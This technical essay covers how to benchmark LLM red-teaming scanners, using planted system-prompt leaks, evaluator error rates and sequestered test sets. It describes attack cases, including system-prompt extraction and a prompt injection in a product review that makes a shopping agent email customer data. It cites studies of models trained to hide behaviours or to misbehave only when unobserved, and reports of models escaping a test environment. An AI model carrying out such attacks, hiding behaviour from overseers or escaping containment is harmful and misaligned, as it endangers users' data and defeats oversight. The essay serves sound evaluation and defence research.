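Nobody can calculate what share of a real model's weaknesses a scanner finds, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the model has. This share would be the obvious way to rate a scanner. If a chatbot had 50 weaknesses and a scanner found 30 of them, it would score 60%. It also isn't clear what to count, since a hundred working rewordings of one jailbreak could count as one weakness or as a hundred.

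Ecologists have a method for estimating a total they can't observe, but it would underestimate the number of weaknesses in an LLM because it assumes independent samples, and scanners share attacks. In 2024, for example, garak and PyRIT both included the same gradient-based attack. Suppose one scanner finds 40 weaknesses, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second scanner found 30% of what the first one found, so if the two worked independently, its 30 finds would be about 30% of everything, and the total would be about 100. Shared attacks increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. If 24 weaknesses appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be only 50.

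A clean scan is hard to interpret when the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown, a point *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes about agents. A test suite can avoid this problem only if the tester knows the right answers in advance.

### Giskard's case against comparison

Giskard, a scanner vendor, doubts that a standard test suite is possible. In *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026*, the company's John-Mathews and Combessie (2026) write that testers can measure how many known vulnerabilities a traditional security tool detects. They argue that this doesn't work for AI because failures depend too heavily on each company's use case, data and users. A scanner that reports 200 issues on a demonstration chatbot, in their example, may miss the one false statement that gets a company sued.

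Giskard has an interest in this argument because it sells a service that adapts tests to each customer, and it puts its own product first among nine in the article. It also exaggerates the contrast with older tools. NIST had no full list of the bugs in large real programs either, so it planted some. An evaluator's accuracy on stored responses also doesn't depend on how many weaknesses any target has.

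GreyZone, a benchmark of red-teaming tools, answers the question more directly, at least for agents. It is built on 10 independently developed open-source applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant and an online shop. Each of its 46 scenarios specifies the application's starting state, a security policy, the violation the attacker should try to cause, and what the attacker may interact with. A separate program inspects the application to see whether the violation happened, regardless of what the tool reported. Zhou and colleagues have connected four tools (Promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam) but describe only two preliminary case studies, both with Promptfoo. GreyZone therefore shows that such a comparison can be set up, but it doesn't yet rank the tools.

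Giskard's position on whether a result on one target carries over to another is better supported. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and gave an AI investigator various tools for finding them. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 when it had transcripts from an automated auditing tool called Petri. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, ordinary chat did better, with 60 successes against 37 for Petri. Someone who tested the tools on only one of these behaviours would have picked the less effective tool for the other.

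A standard suite can therefore compare scanners on named weaknesses, but a company could learn little about its own product from a single overall ranking and would still have to test its application.

### Three kinds of test material

| Material | What the tester knows in advance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled transcript set | Whether each stored attack succeeded | Evaluator accuracy |
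| Reference targets with planted weaknesses | That a particular weakness exists and can be exploited | Attack strength and coverage |
| Sound targets and benign responses | That a particular weakness is absent, or that a response is harmless | False alarms |

Of the three, a labelled transcript set takes the fewest resources to use. Each record should include everything the evaluator would receive in a real scan, including the attacker's goal, the whole conversation and, for an agent, the log of its actions. It should also include the definition of success used to label it and each labeller's individual vote.

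Within each attack category, the set should contain similar numbers of successful and failed attacks. If only 5% of attacks in a category work, 200 randomly chosen responses would include about 10 successes, and each one the evaluator missed would lower its measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. With 100 successes and 100 failures, each miss would lower it by one point. However, a balanced set has a much higher success rate than a real scan of a well-defended target, so the share of reported successes that are real will look much too high for such a target unless the tester recalculates it for a realistic success rate.

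The successes and failures should also come from the same target models. If most of the successes came from a talkative model and most of the failures from a terse one, an evaluator could score well by recognising the model's style. Code-analysis benchmarks have had this problem. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that artefacts in synthetic test programs let language models infer the type of vulnerability without analysing the code. It also cites a study of common vulnerability datasets that found 20–71% of the labels were wrong and 17–99% of the samples were duplicates. Duplicates would be especially harmful if one copy were in a public practice set and the other in the secret test.

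A standard test suite could start from the 1,045 hand-labelled responses in the first Fujitsu study, but these come from four 2024 models and exclude every doubtful case.

### Planting a weakness

A tester can plant a weakness either in the application around the model or, through training, in the model itself.

Trained weaknesses are harder to control. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models in two ways, on documents describing the behaviour or on example conversations. Their best tool raised the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. It largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then trained more thoroughly not to confess. A suite containing only models trained on documents would have greatly overstated how useful the tool was on other models.

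Training a weakness into a model may also fail. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models to check whether each showed its planted behaviour clearly when compared with the original model. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the behaviours in all their larger models, so the check probably has to be repeated for every base model.

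At the other extreme, the tester can hide a weakness too well. Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, and paired each with a control that lacked the behaviour. None of the ten prompting techniques tried, with 100 responses per model for each, distinguished the models from their controls. Every scanner would score zero on a weakness like that, so it could not be used to compare them.

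Each planted weakness therefore needs a known attack that works on it, with a measured success rate. However, *VAST* (2026), a set of test environments for AI agents that attack computer systems, warns that a running service and a successful attack don't prove that the scenario contains the mechanism its builders claim. Seven of its own topics were withdrawn after an audit. The simplest safeguard is to remove the planted flaw and run the attack again. If the attack still works, the target has some other weakness, and the test isn't measuring the planted one.

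### One planted weakness, from construction to score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether scanners can find a leak of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from the application's builder. The tester sets up an assistant for an imaginary hotel, using an open model on their own machine so that the model stays the same between tests. The system prompt contains a marker, a random string of 16 letters and digits. The tester changes the marker for every run so that no scanner can contain it beforehand.

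The tester should write the marker into an instruction that the assistant needs, such as one naming the reference for staff bookings. If the marker is separate from the instructions, a model can presumably repeat them and leave it out. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) examined two defensive tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that put such a marker in front of the system prompt by default, and reported that Vigil's check missed leaks even after a modification.

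The tester then makes a sound version by removing only the marker from the prompt. The model never receives the marker, so it can't reveal it.

The suite must also specify how difficult the marker is to extract. A known attack might succeed on most attempts when the model has no instruction to keep the marker secret, but on only 2% when it has a firm one. At a 2% success rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one leak in about 18% of runs, and 100 attempts in about 87%, so every scanner must have the same number of attempts.

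The tester records all traffic between the scanner and the target and searches it for the marker, including in common encodings. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) notes that a check on the output alone can't distinguish a leaked secret from one the model copied from the question. So a response counts as a leak only if the marker had not already appeared in the scanner's messages.

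Here are invented results for one scanner, with 20 runs on each version:

| Outcome of the run | Flawed version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Marker leaked and the scanner reported a leak | 12 | 0 |
| Marker leaked but the scanner reported nothing | 2 | 0 |
| No leak, but the scanner reported one | 1 | 3 |
| No leak and no report | 5 | 17 |

The scanner's own reports would give it 13 finds out of 20, but one of those was a false alarm on a run where nothing leaked. The real detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and it has two parts:

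$$\underbrace{\frac{12}{20}}_{\text{detection}} = \underbrace{\frac{14}{20}}_{\text{attack worked}} \times \underbrace{\frac{12}{14}}_{\text{evaluator noticed}}$$

The attacks worked in 70% of runs, and the evaluator detected 86% of those, giving an overall detection rate of 60%. Another scanner could reach the same rate with attacks that always worked and an evaluator that missed 40% of the leaks, but its developer would have to fix the evaluator, not the attacks. On the sound version, the first scanner raised a false alarm in 3 of 20 runs.

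The traffic log also helps measure coverage. If a scanner scores zero and the log contains no attempt to extract the system prompt, the scanner lacks that attack. Repeating the test with other planted weaknesses shows how many the scanner tries to exploit.

### What "sound" can mean

Attacking a model thoroughly and seeing nothing go wrong does not show that it is a sound target. Feng and Stiller explain that anyone can verify a leak quickly by running the prompt that caused it, but proving that no prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete for general models with no randomness in their output. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

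They also measured how much a limited search misses. They planted secrets in models by fine-tuning and ran every one of 4,096 possible prompts for each secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt produced a leak. A random sample of 256 of those prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of the combinations on average. The arithmetic is simple. The sample covers a sixteenth of the prompts, so if $k$ of them leak, the chance of missing them all is about

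$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^k,$$

which is 94% for one leaking prompt, 52% for ten and 4% for fifty. Real attackers also have far more than 4,096 prompts to choose from.

The same caution applies to strong commercial models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a security research non-profit, reports that 1,500 attacks on each model found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attack counted as universal only if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, so one that worked on half of them would not have been counted.

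A sound target is therefore one that the tester built without a named weakness, like the hotel assistant without a marker. It may have other weaknesses, so if a scanner reports that it got the sound assistant to write malware, the tester has to read the log before calling that a false alarm.

Benign responses can test the evaluator for the same fault with less work. The useful ones resemble successful attacks, because plain answers to plain questions are too easy to judge. Examples include a villain's threats in a short story, a lesson on recognising fraudulent emails, and a refusal that repeats the request. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that scan code, includes 120 "false-positive traps" based on the same idea.

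### Which attacks to include

The suite's designers have to decide which attacks to include. CSET recommends starting a red-teaming exercise with a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the circumstances in which they could matter. A standard suite has to serve many systems, so it needs several threat models and a published list of attack categories.

The test suite could take its categories from two existing lists. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications names the main risks, such as prompt injection, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. The lists work best together because the same risk can arise through several techniques, but neither is adequate as it stands. OWASP's 2025 list includes supply-chain weaknesses, such as a tampered model file, which no scanner can find by sending prompts. OWASP also has a separate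 Top 10 for agents, whose first two entries, according to John-Mathews and Combessie, are hijacking an agent's goal and misusing its tools.

The attack categories have to be narrow enough that scanners' scores within each one are comparable. Brokman and colleagues sorted about 35 types of attack into five groups. Their context-and-continuation group contained garak's prompts asking a model to continue offensive text, along with Giskard's tests for stereotypes, disclosure of information and badly formatted answers, so a score for the whole group compares scanners on different tasks.

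Each language needs its own samples, labelled by people who speak it well. Of the four scanners in that study, only PyRIT and Giskard supported languages other than English. An English-only suite would not have shown this difference.

Attacks that span several messages also need to be handled separately, since a scanner may continue or stop depending on each reply. The transcript set should store whole conversations, with labels showing when the attack first succeeded. The first Fujitsu study used only 20 multi-turn prompts, so a different result in one conversation would change the success rate by five percentage points.

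A retrieval system looks up documents and adds passages from them to the model's prompt. Those documents may contain an attack, so the scanner must be able to insert attacks into documents. In one GreyZone scenario, the attacker poses as a third-party seller in a shop and can only submit a product review. The attacker tries to make a customer's shopping agent email private account and order information to the seller. The checking program searches the outgoing mail for real customer data.

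Testers need records like this for any agent that uses tools, since its final message may be just "DONE", as John-Mathews and Combessie observe. Attacks can also leave changes that affect the next run, so Zhou and colleagues restore the shop's data from a saved copy each time. If a run times out or the attack never reaches the agent, they count the run as having too little evidence, since neither outcome shows that the agent resisted.

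Ten attack categories, three languages, single and multi-turn attacks, and three types of application (plain chatbots, retrieval systems and agents) make 180 combinations. Testing them all with 100 labelled responses each would take 18,000 labels, about 17 times as many as Brokman and colleagues produced. A first version would have to cover all ten categories in one language and take smaller samples elsewhere. It should list the combinations it doesn't test, so that nobody mistakes them for passes.

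How attacks are chosen within a category also matters. FAR.AI assembled attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided attacks yielded 385. Random selection lets a tester estimate how a scanner would do on similar material, but few of the attacks succeed. Experts can add more successful ones, provided the suite records which attacks they chose.

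### A shared platform, and scores that stay comparable

Brokman and colleagues propose a single platform where developers would upload their scanners. The platform would compare the scanners, let developers track their results over time, and show them where to improve. Its tests and criteria would change continuously as new attacks appeared.

A standard suite could connect all tools to its test applications as GreyZone does, through one common interface that offers only the actions a scenario allows. A small adapter connects each tool to the interface. Promptfoo and PyRIT can still generate attacks in their own ways, but both get the same access.

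Continuously updating the test suite makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If a scanner scored 80% in March and 73% in September, it may have got worse, or the test may have got harder. Freezing the suite would solve this, but it would soon consist of old attacks that every developer had prepared for. Contamination can also happen without cheating, because the training data for an LLM judge's underlying model may have included a public transcript set and its labels.

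A reasonable compromise is to publish numbered releases that don't change after publication, and to reuse some items from each release in the next. Suppose release 2 has 1,000 items, of which 300 come from release 1. The scanner that fell from 80% to 73% scores 80% on the 300 shared items both times, so it must score 70% on the 700 new ones. The scanner is as good as before and the new items are harder. A competitor tested only on release 2 scores 82% on the shared items and 72% on the new ones, for a total of 75%. It is slightly ahead on both parts, and the two scanners can be compared on release 2 without using last spring's 80%.

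If the next version of a scanner jumped to 92% on the shared items but stayed at 70% on the rest, the most likely explanation would be that its developer had seen the shared items. The platform could also keep an old copy of an open-source scanner, leave its judge and attack-writing model unchanged, and run it on every release of the test. Any change in its score would then come from the test or from random variation.

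New test items have to differ from existing ones in substance. *VAST* warns that cosmetic rewriting can make a benchmark look more varied than it is, and counts underlying mechanisms separately from the versions built on them. Changing the hotel assistant to a clinic assistant makes the text harder for a scanner to recognise, but the item still tests the same leak and doesn't increase the number of weaknesses the suite covers.

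A scanner's score on release 2 measures its accuracy on those 1,000 items. A claim about prompt leaks in general needs a wider margin of uncertainty, because another sample of items could have been easier or harder. Jamison (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones, and that the two need different calculations.

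### Sequestered tests and NIST's AITE

Overlapping items are useful only while they stay secret. A sequestered test set is hidden from the makers of the tested products, who hand over their products for someone else to run.

NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit a model. NIST runs the models on the data, scores them all with the same metric, and publishes a table with each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive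 material that isn't secret.

AITE does not test scanners. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

| Field | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

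According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the evaluation period opened in August. The programme is in the first of four phases, in which it accepts very few outside tests and models. NIST plans to add language tasks later and eventually to run hundreds of tests. It warns that the present collection is small, so readers shouldn't expect similar performance on new data or tasks. It also states that its reports don't endorse any product.

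An evaluator test would fit this procedure well, because a labelled transcript set is a dataset with a task, and an LLM judge is a model that reads text and returns a label. A data provider could in principle offer such a set to NIST once the programme has room for it.

A whole scanner would fit less well, since it has to exchange messages with a running target. If its attacks come from its maker's servers, as with Promptfoo, those servers also receive the target's replies, so the test is no longer fully sequestered after the first run. The same happens when an evaluator sends secret transcripts to a commercial model. A laboratory could require makers to supply versions that run entirely on its own machines, but these might differ from what customers use. Otherwise it would have to retire a target once a maker's servers had received its replies, or change the target's details for each run,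 as with the random marker.

Makers could also learn about a secret test from their scores. A maker allowed to submit 200 slightly different evaluators could keep whichever changes raise the score, without ever seeing a test item. The platform would need to limit submissions and avoid reporting results for individual items.

Nobody outside the laboratory can check the labels in a sequestered test set. SonarSource could dispute the OWASP Benchmark's labels because they were public. Publishing most of each release after it retires would let outsiders check those labels, though only once the release is no longer in use.

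### Dangerous test content

The most useful test material is often dangerous to publish. An evaluator test needs responses in which an attack succeeded, and in some categories those responses contain working malware or instructions for making a weapon. Attack prompts that work against current products are also dangerous to publish.

A harmless substitute is enough for many tests. The hotel's marker is worthless to a thief, but extracting it takes a scanner the same work as extracting a real password. Similarly, a test can have an agent send imaginary money from a simulated account. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use online business services, attacks only synthetic copies of those services. Its builders published the code and service descriptions, and they review every submission before running it, partly to spot signs of misuse.

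Substitutes work less well for content that someone has to interpret. If the tester blacks out the dangerous steps in a chemistry answer, an evaluator can no longer judge whether the answer was useful. Such items belong in the sequestered part of the suite, which only the people who label them and run the test can access. The public part can show the format and the labelling rules with milder examples.

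Developers can publish a benchmark's results while keeping its questions private. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with a NIST centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, so keeping them private protects the public. It also protects the validity of the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a Scale executive who considered it essential to hold the data back, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale still published overall results for about 30 models.

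A scanner that attacks with an autonomous agent may itself be a hazard. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that AITE began soon after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A laboratory running such agents would have to cut them off from the internet, which again rules out scanners that depend on their makers' servers, unless the laboratory allowed a narrow, monitored connection.

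Finally, a scanner may find a flaw that nobody planted. This matters little in an invented hotel assistant, but GreyZone uses applications that people also run outside the laboratory. The suite's rules should require the tester to report such a flaw privately to the application's developers and to withhold the transcript until the developers have had time to fix it.

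## How accurate should a scanner have to be, and how would it show it?

Brokman and colleagues suggest that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators and apply it to each class of vulnerabilities separately. A scanner whose evaluator falls below the threshold for a class would not qualify to detect that class, even if it has probes for it. A scanner could therefore qualify to detect leaked passwords but not malware requests. They give no number for the threshold and don't explain how to show that a scanner's evaluator meets it.

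The threshold is hard to set because it depends on how people use the scan. Plain accuracy is also the wrong measure to base it on.

### Why plain accuracy is a poor criterion

Suppose a scanner makes 1,000 attempts on a target and 100 of them succeed. Its evaluator has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so its accuracy is also 90%. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 failures. The scanner therefore reports a success rate of 18% when the true rate is 10%, and half of its 180 reported successes are false. A rule that required only 90% accuracy would pass this evaluator. It would also pass one that never reported a success, because 900 of the 1,000 attempts failed.

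*Agentic Security* gives a formula for the share of reported successes that are real. It is easiest to use in the form of odds:

$$\text{odds that a reported success is real} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}},$$

where $p$ is the true success rate. In the example, the first factor is 1/9 and the second is 9, so the odds are even. The survey's researchers met the problem in their own work, when a test run reported many successful jailbreaks and most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They put the sensitivity of typical pattern-matching evaluators at roughly 90% and the false-alarm rate at roughly 30%. With those figures and a true rate of 10%, only one reported success in four would be real.

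On a weak target, where half of all attacks work, the evaluator from the first example would do much better, and 90% of its reported successes would be real. A standard therefore can't set a minimum for this share without also specifying the target. It can set minimums for sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend directly on how many attacks work.

The direction of the error also depends on the target. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show, an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is

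$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

This point is at 87% for Microsoft's refusal check, so the check would exaggerate the success rate on almost any target. It is at about 22% for Microsoft's direct judge, which would make weak targets look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the evaluator's two error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Solving the first section's formula, $ASR = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$, for $p$ gives

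$$p = \frac{ASR + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in a paper on estimating how common a condition is from screening test results. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. In the first example, it gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 10%, which is the true rate.

This is an argument against having a threshold, because an evaluator doesn't need to be accurate if somebody has measured its error and anyone can correct the rate it reports. But the correction only works under fairly strict conditions.

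The denominator is Youden's index, $J$, which the OWASP Benchmark also uses as its score. When $J$ is zero, the evaluator's labels contain no information about success, and the correction is impossible. When $J$ is small, the correction magnifies every other error. A reported rate that is one percentage point too high shifts the corrected rate by 1.25 points when $J$ is 0.8 and by five points when $J$ is 0.2.

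The formula can also give a negative success rate when the reported rate is lower than the evaluator's false-alarm rate, which can happen by chance or because the evaluator behaves differently on this target. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an LLM judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover the missed successes when the evaluator reports none. Rounding the negative estimate up to zero would make the target look flawless.

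Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited number of labelled responses. Suppose a tester measured them on 100 successful and 100 failed attacks and got 90% for each. Even if the scan were large enough to make its own sampling error negligible, a corrected attack success rate of 10% would have a margin of about seven percentage points either way. Nearly all of that margin comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on the failed attacks. When the success rate is low, most attacks in a scan fail, and a small error in specificity affects the count for all of them. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels better. Of the 200 labels here, it would assign about 164 to failed attacks and 36 to successful ones, reducing the margin to a little over five points. A balanced set is still better for testing an evaluator's sensitivity, so the best mix depends on what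 the tester wants to measure.

A tester who can get 200 human labels could also skip the evaluator and use them all on randomly chosen responses from the target. In this example, the margin of error would be about four points, smaller than with either version of the correction. Lee and colleagues calculate when each approach is more precise. For an evaluator with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the corrected scan is more precise only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. If sensitivity and specificity are both below about 85%, human labels alone are always more precise.

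This is a rough reason to treat 85% as a floor, although it assumes that the tester uses the labels for only one target. If the error rates stayed the same across targets, one set of labels could be used for hundreds of scans, and even a mediocre evaluator might be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on human votes about which of two chatbot answers was better, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels. On an easier benchmark, a cheaper judge was accurate enough to do so.

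### When error rates differ between targets

Reusing one set of labels for many targets is only safe if the evaluator makes the same proportion of errors on each. Otherwise, it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose sensitivity is 90% on two targets, but the evaluator raises more false alarms on the first, perhaps because it misreads that model's polite way of refusing:

| | Target A | Target B |
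|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Specificity on this target | 80% | 90% |
| Reported success rate | 27% | 26% |
| Corrected with each target's own error rates | 10% | 20% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 85% | 16% | 14.7% |

Target B is twice as vulnerable, but the scanner reports it as slightly safer. Correcting each target's rate with its own specificity restores the right order. Correcting both rates with the average specificity leaves the order wrong and makes it look slightly more convincing, because dividing by $J$ enlarges the false difference between them.

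Equal accuracy would not prevent this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two targets where half of all attacks work and the judge is 80% accurate, yet the scanner would report an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first target, and 76% and 84% on the second. $J$ is 0.6 on both, so comparing $J$ wouldn't reveal the problem either, and a tester has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

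Real models do differ in this way. The same paper cites an attack study in which both judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. This was rare with other models. The attack method can matter too, since nonsense strings may produce confused answers that a judge counts as successful attacks.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two models in real data, though with exam questions instead of attacks. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's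 answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Using separate error rates for the two models gave a difference of almost zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler ranked the models correctly with another method, PPI++, which starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight, but it still overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 15 points.

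On maths questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's $J$ was similar for both, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler therefore treats $J$ and the difference in $J$ between models as warning signs, not acceptance criteria. A low $J$ is a good reason to distrust a result, but an acceptable $J$ doesn't prove the result is right.

### Which mistakes cost more

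For developers who scan a product before release, missed attacks are usually worse than false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attack attempts succeed. An evaluator with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity would find 19 and raise 147 false alarms. One with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity would find 14 and raise about 20 false alarms. The first finds five more successful attacks but raises 127 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing one successful attack is worse than having to check about 25 harmless responses.

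That will often be true, with two reservations. If all 20 successes exploit the same weakness, either evaluator would reveal it, and checking the extra false alarms would be wasted effort. And a team that has to read 147 false alarms after every build may stop reading them.

In an audit, missed attacks are also harder to correct than false alarms. A reviewer can remove the second evaluator's false alarms by reading the 34 responses it reported as successes, but would have to search the other 966 to find the six it missed. The audited company will probably dispute false alarms but has no reason to complain about missed attacks. An audit therefore needs a firm minimum for sensitivity, even when people check every reported success.

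False alarms matter much more if the auditor compares the raw success rate with a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust such a limit for an imperfect evaluator. Suppose the limit is a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. A target exactly at the limit would have a reported rate of 18% on average. The auditor then has to subtract a safety margin, because the scan is a sample and the error rates are estimates. Suppose the scan makes 1,000 attempts, the error rates are estimated from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of passing a target at the limit. The reported rate must then be below about 13%. A target with a true rate of 4% would have roughly an even chance of passing.

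With a limit of 1%, the same evaluator would be nearly useless. A target would pass only if its reported rate were below about 6%, but even a flawless target would be reported at about 10% and would fail nine times out of ten. The required specificity therefore depends on how strict the limit is. An evaluator that raises false alarms on a tenth of failed attacks can't check a 1% limit without a very large number of human labels.

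Brokman and colleagues' proposal is incomplete for clean results, because weak attacks can produce a clean result even if the evaluator is perfect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a clean result is informative only if the procedure finds the problem much more often when it exists than when it doesn't. Measuring this requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem.

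The scanner tested on the hotel assistant in the previous section reported a real leak in 60% of runs on the flawed version and a false one in 15% of runs on the sound version. Suppose an auditor thinks a similar assistant has a 50% chance of having this weakness. One clean run should reduce that probability to about 32%. If the scanner had raised false alarms in 60% of runs on the sound version, a clean run would not have changed the probability. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently would weaken the evidence further. A standard that lets people rely on clean scans should therefore set a minimum detection rate on reference targets, as well as a minimum accuracy for evaluators.

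Buyers who compare products need a scanner's evaluator to have similar error rates on each one. An evaluator that misses 20% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones on every product will rank the products correctly if the scan is large enough. A more accurate evaluator may rank them wrongly if most of its errors are on one product. For this use, a standard could limit how much sensitivity and specificity differ between products. Checking this would require labelled responses from several quite different models.

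### How many labelled responses a test needs

An evaluator that catches 19 of 20 successful attacks has a measured sensitivity of 95%, but its true sensitivity could easily be lower. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 95%, a test must give an evaluator with a sensitivity of exactly 95% less than a 5% chance of passing. If the test allows no misses, that chance is $0.95^n$, where $n$ is the number of successful attacks, and it first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. Testing 25 categories separately, the number that Erez and colleagues tested in garak, would take 1,475 successful attacks.

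A test without any allowed misses is hard on good evaluators. Allowing a few makes it fairer but requires more labels:

| Misses allowed | Successful attacks per category | For 25 categories | Chance that an evaluator with 97% sensitivity passes one category | With 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,475 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 2,325 | 23% | 76% |
| 3 | 153 | 3,825 | 32% | 93% |

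Showing that specificity is above 95% takes the same number of failed attacks, so testing both sensitivity and specificity in 25 categories would need at least 2,950 labelled responses. That is almost three times as many as Brokman and colleagues labelled. Their sets for each scanner and type of attack had between about 45 and 140 items, including both successful and failed attacks. If 30 items in a set were successful attacks and an evaluator detected them all, the tester could claim a sensitivity above about 90%, but not above 95%.

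With 25 categories, an evaluator whose true sensitivity is 95% in every category would pass about one by luck. An evaluator with 99% sensitivity would have only a 17% chance of passing all 25, even in the most generous version of the test in the table. If scanners are qualified for each class separately, as Brokman and colleagues propose, failing one category by bad luck doesn't disqualify a scanner in the others.

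All these numbers hold only if the responses are unrelated. If a tester wrote ten versions of each of 59 attacks, the set would have 590 items, but an evaluator that misjudged one version would probably misjudge others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 590 responses would provide about as much information as 107 unrelated ones.

NIST's February 2026 guidance on benchmark statistics addresses this kind of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed test items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar items. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but could not be distinguished by generalized accuracy.

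A pass mark for evaluators should refer to generalized accuracy, since a buyer wants to know how well the evaluator will do on responses from the next scan. Running an LLM judge ten times on the same 59 responses is a useful way to measure how consistent it is on each one, but it doesn't replace new responses because it gives no information about items outside the set.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate both how difficult each item is and how capable each system is. This method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate inconsistency on a single item from differences between items. In one of NIST's examples, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but on one task their answers to the same question were more consistent and their results varied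 more between questions. An evaluator that judges the same response inconsistently could improve if the scanner ran it several times and took a majority vote, but one that always fails on the same responses needs better instructions or a different model.

On a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Experts who hand-pick "easy" and "hard" responses to test an LLM judge may be equally poor at guessing which ones it will get wrong.

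### Numerical limits in existing rules

Numerical thresholds for scanners are hard to find in existing AI rules. China's national standard on the safety of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Issued by the market regulator, SAMR, as *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), it has chapters on training data, models and safety measures, but none on the tools that do the testing. Its assessment methods are in an informative appendix, which offers guidance and doesn't impose requirements. An earlier Chinese technical document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, likewise applies to service providers that carry out safety assessments.

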